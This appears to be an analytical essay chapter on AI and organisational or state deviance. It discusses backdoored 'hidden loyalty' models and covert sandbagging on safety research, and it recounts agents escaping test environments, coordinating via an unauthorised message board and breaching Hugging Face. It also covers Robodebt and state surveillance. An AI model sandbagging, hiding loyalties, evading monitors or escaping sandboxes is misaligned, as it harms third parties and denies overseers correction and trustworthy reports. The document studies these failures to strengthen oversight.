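- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone at a developer could train a model to serve that person secretly while it appears to serve its users. If the developer then used the model to help build its successors, the loyalty could spread to them, and an army might buy systems that already answer to somebody else.
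- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Stix and colleagues warn that the power a developer gained this way could disrupt democratic institutions.

For a coup that relies on AI to succeed, the systems would have to replace people in physical jobs as well as desk jobs, or at least make the remaining people easy to coerce. The state would have to give the systems enough control, and any hidden loyalty would have to survive testing. Other groups would also have to lack AI systems strong enough to resist. No such coup has happened, so the case for this threat rests on reasoning about capabilities and on the history of ordinary coups.

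Hidden loyalties are technically plausible. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Lasting loyalty to a person would be much more complex than responding to a trigger, because the model would have to work out what that person wants in situations its trainer never imagined.

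Some of these coups also fall outside organisational deviance. An executive who secretly makes a company's models personally loyal to him or her is betraying the company, much as an embezzler does, so the company has a strong reason to look for this. If a government's leaders want the obedient systems, there may be nobody above them with the same reason to look.

### Losing the power to refuse without a plot

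Even if nobody is trying to seize power, AI could remove the check that soldiers and officials provide. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on those people for taxes, administrative work and military service. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army.

On one account, security forces restrain a government in two ways. If a government badly harms the groups it recruits from, its soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. AI weakens both restraints as it takes over the security forces' work. It also makes surveillance more powerful, which makes protest less effective.

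Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why states would want this change anyway. States that rely on people may fall behind their rivals, AI can make administration cheaper and more consistent, and AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not challenge authority out of personal conviction. As historical support, they cite states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. The comparison is suggestive, although political scientists disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy.

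Suppose a police force replaces forty analysts with an AI system because its budget has fallen. One of them would have refused to compile a list of protesters, and the force loses that analyst without intending to remove a safeguard. Six years later, a new government asks for such a list. In the terms of Michalowski and Kramer's model, replacing the analysts removed a control before anyone had a motive to exploit its absence. The decision was lawful and perhaps sensible, and it was not organisational deviance because it broke no norm that existed at the time.

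Preventing a planned seizure of power means looking for a secret, such as a hidden loyalty, an unexplained training run or a few people with unusual access. The police case involves no secret, so someone would have had to ask, before the analysts left, which orders they might have refused and what would replace that check. People reviewing a budget are unlikely to ask this, because the accounts show no benefit from refusals that have not yet been needed.

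The people AI might replace sometimes do wrong themselves. Soldiers carried out the massacre at My Lai, and officials can use their discretion to take bribes and persecute minorities as well as to show mercy. Kulveit and colleagues accept that an AI-run state might have less crime and less petty corruption.

The strongest reason to worry is that copies of one AI model will probably all respond to an order in much the same way. Forty analysts have different consciences, so an order that most of them would accept may still reach one who objects or tells others about it. If the developer has trained the model well, its copies could refuse an unlawful order more uniformly than any human staff would, but if not, perhaps none of them would refuse.

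### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Several legal scholars want AI agents to be built to refuse illegal instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It argues that developers should design them to obey the law, because otherwise they could do things that would be crimes if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies this to the state, arguing that before a government gives agents any of its power, someone should verify that they will obey the law even when instructed to break it.

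The proposal would also give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the central innovation and examines the proposal's legal foundations separately from its technical constraints. The separation is useful because a parliament could impose duties on AI agents before engineers know how to make a model fulfil them.

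Military law has a standard for when subordinates must refuse orders. At Calley's trial, the judge told the jury that a soldier is "obliged to respond, not as a machine, but as a person". Obedience excuses a soldier unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Kelman and Hamilton say this standard favours obedience. An AI agent could reasonably be held to a stricter one, because the reasons for leniency towards soldiers, fear and the risk of punishment for disobeying, don't clearly apply to a model.

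Some developers have published rules of this kind. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models makes the same argument as premise 4, and therefore asks Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for model behaviour, includes some rules that neither customers nor users can override. These documents do not show how reliably the models comply, and Anthropic's constitution exempts some specialised models.

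A law-following model would also carry out harmful orders that are lawful. The benefits agency in the earlier example had its lawyers' written approval, and a government with a large enough majority can change the law before giving the order. Developers could train models to apply a moral standard as well, but a private company would then decide which lawful orders a government's systems carry out. Many people would welcome that under a tyrant but object to it under a government they had voted for.

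Dividing the work among copies of a model creates a different problem. Suppose one copy gathers names from public posts, another matches them to addresses, and a third plans the quickest route between the addresses. None of them has enough information to recognise that they are producing a list of protesters for the police to visit. The effect resembles routinisation, but it comes from missing information rather than from psychology. A person doing one of these jobs might learn the rest from a colleague at lunch, but a copy of a model usually has only the information that the operator supplies.

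A model's refusal is useful only if the operator can't retrain it to comply or switch to a less restricted version, so developers' internal access rules matter as much as the model's training. Outsiders would also need to confirm that the model refuses in use as well as in official tests. Regulators failed to make the equivalent check on Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emissions limits in official tests but not on the road.

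O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have solved these problems, and call their article "only a first step". A larger group, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), cautiously endorsed law-following agents as a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

### Hidden refusals and the value of logs

Models can also refuse without telling anyone. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 percent when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model showed essentially no difference. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and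 OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

The finding weakens the idea that machines simply do as they are told. But hidden refusal is a poor substitute for open refusal, even though people living under bad governments have often been grateful for reluctant officials who worked slowly or lost files on purpose. In this case, the hidden refusal slowed the work without stopping it, and it affected research meant to make AI safer. Because it was hidden, nobody could challenge the model's reasons or correct a misunderstanding. An organisation that discovers this behaviour will also try to train it out, and may make the model less willing to refuse openly.

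Logs are a more promising replacement for human witnesses. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Kelman and Hamilton could not establish exactly what the officers at My Lai had ordered, because there was apparently nothing in writing and the survivors' memories were self-serving. The operator of an AI agent can store every instruction the agent receives.

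If a manager tells a system to falsify a return, the log contains proof, but if the manager asks for higher profits and the system works out how to get them, the log contains an innocent instruction and a long series of actions that someone must interpret. The model's written reasoning might help, but OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) indicates that developers cannot always rely on it for monitoring.

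The organisation usually owns the log too, and can decide who reads it and when to delete it. The soldiers who told Ridenhour about My Lai needed nobody's permission, and he had no official role. Laws that protect whistleblowers depend on people like them, and would do little in an agency where the only employees who knew what the system was doing were the ones who had asked for it.

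## Do AI developers show normalised deviance?

Logs of what AI systems do are useful only if somebody acts on them. In May and June 2026, OpenAI staff twice noticed AI agents doing things that the company had tried to prevent, but the work continued. In July, agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Barkett and colleagues cite this incident in what they believe is the first sustained attempt to apply the normalisation of deviance to leading AI developers. They argue that four conditions that preceded earlier disasters are present at these companies: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

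### The argument from earlier disasters

Barkett and colleagues use *Challenger* to illustrate production pressure and false assurance. Their example of structural secrecy is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds that they did not report or analyse, and when several faults coincided they could not tell what the reactor was doing. Barkett and colleagues' example of eroded oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

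AI developers may be in a worse position than any of these organisations. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while the leading AI developers are young and write their safety norms as they go. Without a mature standard, common industry practice becomes the standard. This is worrying, but it also makes the theory of normalised deviance harder to apply, because people cannot come to accept departures from a norm that nobody has set.

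The claim about oversight has the best support, since published documents show that developers write and enforce their own safety policies. But "erosion" is the wrong word, because AI developers have never had an independent regulator like the FAA, which grew too close to Boeing. Having no such oversight can be as dangerous as losing it, but it is not a sign of drift.

The evidence for structural secrecy comes mostly from former employees. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also formerly of OpenAI, made their concerns public too. Barkett and colleagues report that several such accounts describe standards slipping as successive releases caused no visible trouble. These accounts are the closest their argument comes to direct evidence of normalisation.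 However, they may not be representative, because staff who are happy with a company's safety work have less reason to resign and speak out, and no one has yet analysed the testimony systematically.

AI developers clearly compete with one another. Barkett and colleagues make the stronger claim that people who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did. They support this claim mainly by analogy. Three of the four works they cite for it date from 2014 to 2018, too early to show how today's developers decide on releases.

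Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) has a more direct example. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that a company post about its approach to safety subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a well-informed critic's reading of a blog post, not evidence about any particular release.

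False assurance has the weakest support of the four. There is good evidence that standard tests miss dangerous behaviour, but much less that developers treat a run of uneventful releases as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident under this heading, but it fits awkwardly because the main model involved was unreleased and still being tested.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of the problems with their argument. They concede that they have no "smoking gun", because the full record of this kind of failure exists only after a disaster. Resignations and policy revisions could reflect normalisation, but they could also reflect organisations learning under difficult conditions. Engineers could measure O-ring erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. AI developers also employ large safety teams and discuss these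 risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent normalisation if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

They also reply, less convincingly, that the difficulty of seeing AI failures only heightens the concern. That difficulty may well make a failure more dangerous, but it does not make it more likely that normalisation is taking place.

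### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

The Hugging Face incident allows a partial test, because OpenAI published a detailed chronology. OpenAI released *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August, alongside a technical report that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts at 37 pages. The tests involved in the incident measured how well models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. The technical report gives the main events as follows.

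| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not escalate it in a way that led to an adequate response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
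| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Leaders of the response still did not grasp the significance of the message board | Resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an unknown attacker | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
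| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the tests and then to the link with Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed its involvement publicly |

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after on-call staff let the test continue.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Only signs that people notice and then tolerate fit the normalisation of deviance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, summarised the events as OpenAI seeing models escape in late May and letting the evaluation run, which makes it sound like a single decision. In OpenAI's chronology, however, an internal team saw the behaviour in May, and a month later on-call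 staff let a test continue. It is unclear whether the on-call staff knew about the earlier sighting.

Structural secrecy fits this record well. Responders knew by 27 June that agents were using an improvised message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response were still unaware of it on 5 July. Those leaders therefore repaired a security flaw without addressing the cooperation between agents in separate tests, and agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

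How people classified the problem probably contributed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and only later as a result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An engineer who sees a security flaw fixes it, and has no particular reason to call the people who study model behaviour. NASA's booster project had a similar problem once it stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly.

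The best evidence of production pressure is a New York Times report, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees told the Times that no additional security protocols followed (passage reproduced in Marcus, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

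If the employees' account is right, it supports Barkett and colleagues on production pressure but not necessarily on normalisation. The executives had heard a clear warning and put the schedule first, which looks more like the night before the *Challenger* launch than the years of drift that led up to it. Marcus's comparison to the Ford Pinto, the classic example of an amoral calculator, goes too far, since nothing in the Times passage shows that executives expected anyone to come to harm.

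### The missing safeguards

OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections in its products. Leaving some of them out was deliberate and reasonable, because the company wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, which filters that block hacking would have hidden. That reason does not apply to monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which can raise an alarm without limiting what the model can do.

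OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

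The missing monitors look more like an oversight than drift. OpenAI wrote that it had historically focused monitoring on coding use and not on research, so it apparently had no requirement to monitor the tests that anyone could have relaxed.

### Does the incident count as normalisation?

Vaughan showed that NASA's engineers repeatedly reclassified a danger as acceptable and relied on their earlier decisions. OpenAI's chronology contains only the beginning of such a sequence, in which staff noticed that agents were breaking the company's limits on internet access and on communication between agents.

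The advice of Saturday 27 June might be the reclassification. It might also have been a mistake by tired people who thought they were looking at an ordinary test of hacking skills, in which some network scanning is normal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains almost none of the employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the employees accepted the behaviour or misunderstood it.

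According to Fortune, OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their investigation leaves out both the May sighting and the June decision. OpenAI is still reviewing that earlier period itself. On 26 August, it wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it conceded more in its blog post, where it wrote that they "should have".

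The response in early July counts against normalisation. Staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and reported a vulnerability to the company that made it, which they probably would not have done if they had come to see this behaviour as routine. They restarted the tests too soon, but they seem to have believed they had fixed the problem.

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitors on all such training and on all tests in which its more capable models can use tools. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had established a need to stop it. It is unclear whether staff will keep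 to the rule when most alerts prove harmless and a release is due.

### An accident, with lessons for misuse

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as believing "there was no malicious intent". The incident was therefore an accident, not misuse. OpenAI also gained nothing from the breach, so its conduct is weak evidence of how it would treat harm it profited from.

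Some of the controls needed to prevent such an incident are also needed to prevent misuse. Suppose an employee had tried to use the unreleased model to break into a rival's systems that July, disguising the work as one of these tests. No monitor would have read the model's reasoning. A network alert might have fired, but responders could have traced it to an approved test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The employee would also have had to get past other controls, such as those on who can start a test, and OpenAI has not described all of these.

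### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic disclosed similar failures in 2026. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviews four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models reached real systems during hacking exercises. An outside partner had built all four exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. As at OpenAI, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in the company's products. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed malicious software that a model had published.

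Anthropic's auditing before release had not flagged this behaviour, and its first search of the records found only three of the four incidents. These failures to notice fit structural secrecy or plain error better than they fit acceptance.

Anthropic's interpretation also became less reassuring within six weeks, whereas NASA's had moved in the opposite direction. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards the convenient answer.

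On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. The theory would lead us to expect repetition, but at least one of these cases dated from July, so the report does not show that Anthropic tolerated the behaviour after its earlier disclosure. The company responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

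The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran 122 tests in late July with safeguards deliberately turned off and internet access deliberately allowed. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those tests. Three organisations therefore tested dangerous models with reduced safeguards. Barkett and colleagues might call this an industry norm that formed before anyone knew what was safe. But commercial pressure does not explain the institute's choice, because it has no models to sell. The simpler explanation is that all three organisations wanted to know what the models could do without safeguards, and underestimated what they could do.

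### Do safety policies follow safety findings or rivals?

Published safety policies leave a record of a company's behaviour over several years, while incidents show it only briefly. Barkett and colleagues propose using policy revisions to test whether a company is learning or normalising deviance. If it is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information. If it is normalising deviance, they should follow competitive events, the wording should grow more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to rivals should become more entrenched. They do not apply the test to any dated revision.

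Timing alone would make the test far too easy to fail. Suppose rivals make two important announcements a month on average, at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the month before any given revision is

1 − *e*^(−2) ≈ 0.86

Three revisions would then all follow a rival's announcement about 65 percent of the time, even if the company ignored its rivals. Safety findings are also frequent. A fair test therefore needs the date and direction of each change and the company's stated reason for it. Here are five changes by the three developers with the best-known policies.

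| Date | Change | Direction | What it appears to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser, under conditions | Rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrows the kinds of insider that one of its security standards must stop | Looser | Its own release of a new model eight days later |
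| September 2025 | Google's Frontier Safety Framework adds harmful manipulation as a risk and extends some reviews to large-scale internal deployment | Tighter | Safety research |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy drops the commitment to stop training more powerful models if adequate safeguards are not ready | Looser | Rivals, among other reasons |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires monitoring of tests and a pause after unresolved severe alerts | Tighter | The Hugging Face incident |

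The February 2026 change is the clearest match for normalisation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to keep such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic had other reasons, and it added regular public reports on risk. Still, it gave up its strictest promise and cited rivals as a reason, as Barkett and colleagues predict. But it did so openly, after a debate about whether the promise was wise, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied did not realise that they were giving anything up.

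OpenAI's clause is harder to judge. Before using it, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A rival's move is also arguably relevant to safety, because withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm if it is already available elsewhere.

But every developer can make the same argument at once. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar provision, and Google's framework made its adoption of some measures depend partly on whether others adopted them. Suppose one company relaxes a safeguard, a second relaxes its own to a level slightly above the first's, and the first then cites the second. Standards could fall a long way while each company had a precedent and complied with its own policy. This would be normalisation across an industry, which an investigator who looked at one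 company at a time might miss.

Anthropic's change of May 2025 fits neither half of the test, because it followed no obvious finding and no obvious move by a rival. It took effect just before the company released the first model that it placed under the standard. While preparing for the release, staff may have discovered that the old requirement was unclear or impractical, which would be learning, or that they could not meet it in time. The test would be better if it also counted the company's own release dates as competitive events, since people usually feel production pressure as a deadline.

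Google seems to have learned from new information when it added risks to its list, although adding a risk requires little of a company until a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's change of August 2026 was a response to a disaster, not a revision of its published framework. The change plainly followed safety information, but organisations that have drifted also reform after disasters, as NASA did. A company's response to bad news that outsiders have not yet heard is better evidence of whether it has drifted. OpenAI had such news in late May and again on 27 June, and there is no sign that it changed its rules until after Hugging Face was breached.

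Five changes are too few to settle the question, and choosing well-known ones probably over-represents controversial changes. A proper study would code every revision, using coders who don't know which events preceded it.

### Published failures and delayed training

The most obvious evidence against Barkett and colleagues' argument is developers' openness. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published embarrassing details about their own models, and OpenAI let outsiders examine part of the incident. This counts heavily against the idea that the companies hide whatever they can.

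Openness about a practice is weaker evidence against normalisation, because people who think the practice is acceptable, as NASA's engineers did, have little reason to conceal it.

The disclosures are also selective. Hugging Face had announced the breach and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. To its credit, it went public one day after making the connection. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that developers control the record of what their agents did, how they label it and when they publish it. In the runs behind two of OpenAI's reported cases, monitors covered only 20 percent of samples. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public traces to identify agent activity of this kind in March, when the earliest previously known activity was in May. Incident-reporting laws might not have required developers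 to report most of these cases.

Delays are better evidence, because a company has to give something up to make them. In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, though only after a public disaster. Anthropic's delay is more impressive because, according to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had dropped its formal commitment to stop nine months earlier, so anyone relying only on its policy documents would have wrongly predicted no delay.

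The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That figure measures the delay's effect on the world, but judging how much pressure Anthropic was willing to resist requires knowing how much the company gave up. Continuing smaller-scale research would also have reduced that loss. A delay does not rule out normalised deviance, since NASA had postponed launches too.

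### Why normalisation remains a hypothesis

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared several criminological theories with 18 incidents involving AI agents. They concluded that research on organisations and safety broadly fits the incidents, including warnings that staff did not escalate and safeguards that were weaker in tests than in products. They were more cautious about the normalisation of deviance, writing that it "remains a hypothesis" because one episode at each organisation cannot show repeated acceptance, and no developer has published a long enough history of its decisions.

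They prefer an older idea from the British sociologist Barry Turner, who described an "incubation period" in which warnings accumulate before a disaster without anyone recognising what they mean. Turner's idea fits the seven weeks or so between the agents' first message and the outage on 4 July better than Vaughan's does, since there is little sign that people at OpenAI understood the warnings and came to accept them. The difference affects the remedy, because better monitoring and someone to tell would help staff who do not recognise a warning, but staff who have already accepted it would carry on even with better information.

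They are right to be cautious, although their evidence could not have shown much more. They included only incidents that someone had observed and disclosed, and had no cases in which staff noticed an anomaly and stopped in time. They also excluded incidents known only from press reports, which would rule out the ignored warnings that the Times reported.

A developer could settle much of the question with records it already has. It could list every time in the past two years that agents broke a limit in testing, along with staff's decision and the reason they gave. If staff had come to accept the behaviour, the list would show them allowing increasingly serious breaches and citing earlier decisions as justification. If they were learning, similar breaches would lead to a pause sooner each time. OpenAI has published one such decision, the advice of 27 June, but not the reason for it.

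## Government misuse of automated and AI systems

AI developers hold most of the records that would show whether they have drifted into organisational deviance. Governments keep secrets too, but courts, auditors and later governments can sometimes force disclosure. The best-documented case of a state harming its own citizens with an automated system, which contained no AI in the modern sense, comes from an official inquiry.

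### Robodebt: a government acting alone

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) demanded money from welfare recipients based on a calculation that could not show they owed any. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a retired chief justice of Queensland, investigated the scheme, known as Robodebt. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

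DHS compared the income employers had reported to the tax office with the income recipients had declared. If the figures differed, it told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not respond, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole financial year, and recalculated the benefit for every fortnight. But under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight.

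Here is an example with invented numbers. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops working and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other 13. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing anything, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. The student earned nothing while on the benefit and so owes nothing. The system, however, divides the year's earnings by 26:

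averaged income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

alleged overpayment = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

alleged debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

DHS also charged a 10 percent penalty, which raises the demand to $6,435. Averaging has moved earnings from fortnights when the student worked into fortnights when the student did not. It can also hide real overpayments. Someone who claimed all year and earned an undeclared $200 every second fortnight, with no earnings in between, would average $100 a fortnight and appear to owe nothing.

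Robodebt's automation was simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The main change was that DHS took its staff out of the process. Compliance officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting recipients and getting pay records from employers. Robodebt began with 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old rate. To keep costs down, DHS deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters. Robodebt gives some support to premise 4, that automation removes people whose work used to prevent harm, and shows that even simple automation can do this.

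According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. SBS reports that the government recovered more than $750 million.

Officials at DHS started the scheme when ministers wanted savings and were promising to be tough on welfare fraud. They needed the cooperation of the Department of Social Services (DSS), whose lawyers advised in November 2014 that averaging did not accord with the legislation. The Law Society Journal reports that the Commission found no evidence that DSS passed this advice to DHS at the time. That looks like structural secrecy, but in February 2015 DHS sent two ministers a minute noting that DSS thought the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

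Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away.

The normalisation of deviance does not explain this false statement well, but it may help explain why averaging seemed acceptable in the first place. The officials were familiar with averaging because DHS had used it before in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. However, an expert who reported to the Commission and summarised the findings in The Conversation concluded that averaging was completely inconsistent with social security policy since the 1980s.

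Several bodies that should have stopped the scheme did not, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against averaged debts in 2017. But decisions at that level were unpublished, and DHS did not appeal, so his reasoning was not binding in other cases. A Federal Court test case finally succeeded. Deanna Amato, who had worked for only part of the year, brought the case, and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The Robodebt Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, records that the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, then settled a class action and cancelled the averaged debts in 2020. Investigating individuals took much longer. NACC (2026), the Australian National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people referred to it, appeared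 more than a decade after the minute.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders, and to collect telephone and internet records in bulk. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required a court order for such interception and made it a crime to proceed without one. The US government wrote a secret legal opinion denying that there was a legal problem, whereas Robodebt's officials concealed one.

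John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, argued in a secret opinion that the president's wartime powers overrode the Act. The White House did not let even the NSA's lawyers read the opinion. Inspectors general from five agencies reviewed the programme in 2009, and the Justice Department's inspector general called it extraordinary and inappropriate that a single lawyer had made the initial assessment. The secrecy was deliberate rather than structural, and it kept the opinion from people who could have found its errors.

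When new officials at the Justice Department did read it, they found serious errors. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify the programme. President Bush renewed it anyway, but agreed to changes after Comey, the FBI's director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign. Unlike the soldiers who refused to shoot at My Lai, these officials were hard to replace and their resignations would have been public. Even so, their refusal had a limited effect, as the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk but resumed four months later under a secret court order.

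The programme also needed telecommunications companies, which supplied access to their networks and customers' records. In Lasslett's terms, this was corporate-facilitated state crime. The companies received letters assuring them that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. One large company, Qwest, refused to hand over records without a court's approval, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. The NSA had enough other willing partners to continue the programme.

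The *New York Times* revealed the interception in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. In January 2007 the government placed it under the surveillance court's authority. In 2008 Congress passed an Act that let the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, even when the foreigners were talking to Americans. The Act also required courts to dismiss lawsuits against companies that had relied on the government's written assurances, which ended about forty cases.

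Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and might refuse to help next time if courts punished them. This argument has some merit, since a company could not read the secret opinion. But the law already protected companies that received a court order or a proper certification from the attorney general, so they had a way to check. In the deterrence inequality, immunity retroactively sets the penalty to zero. A supplier that expects Congress to grant immunity again has little financial reason to question a government's assurances.

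### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The archive held millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources told the reporters that the unit had used it to prepare air strikes and justify arrests. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft stored or processed data for it.

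Unit 8200 initiated the surveillance and Microsoft enabled it, apparently without knowing what the unit was storing. The clearest norm at issue was Microsoft's terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. International human rights law also protects privacy, though states disagree about how far that protection applies in armed conflict.

In May 2025, Microsoft said it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the *Guardian*'s report, it ordered a second review, which found evidence for parts of the story. In September it disabled the cloud storage and AI services involved.

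The second review relied on Microsoft's business records and internal messages, not the contents of the archive, so some of the evidence had already been available to the company when it gave its earlier reassurance. A supplier can notice an intelligence agency buying an unusual amount of storage without violating the customer's privacy, but someone has to be responsible for finding out the reason.

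Microsoft's withdrawal is the best example so far of a large supplier cutting off a state customer over surveillance, but it was late and limited. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days of the first article, and Microsoft kept other contracts with the Israeli military. There is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped. Microsoft's own staff had protested for more than a year, and it fired several of the protesters. The company changed its position in response to information from outside.

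### Anthropic and the Pentagon

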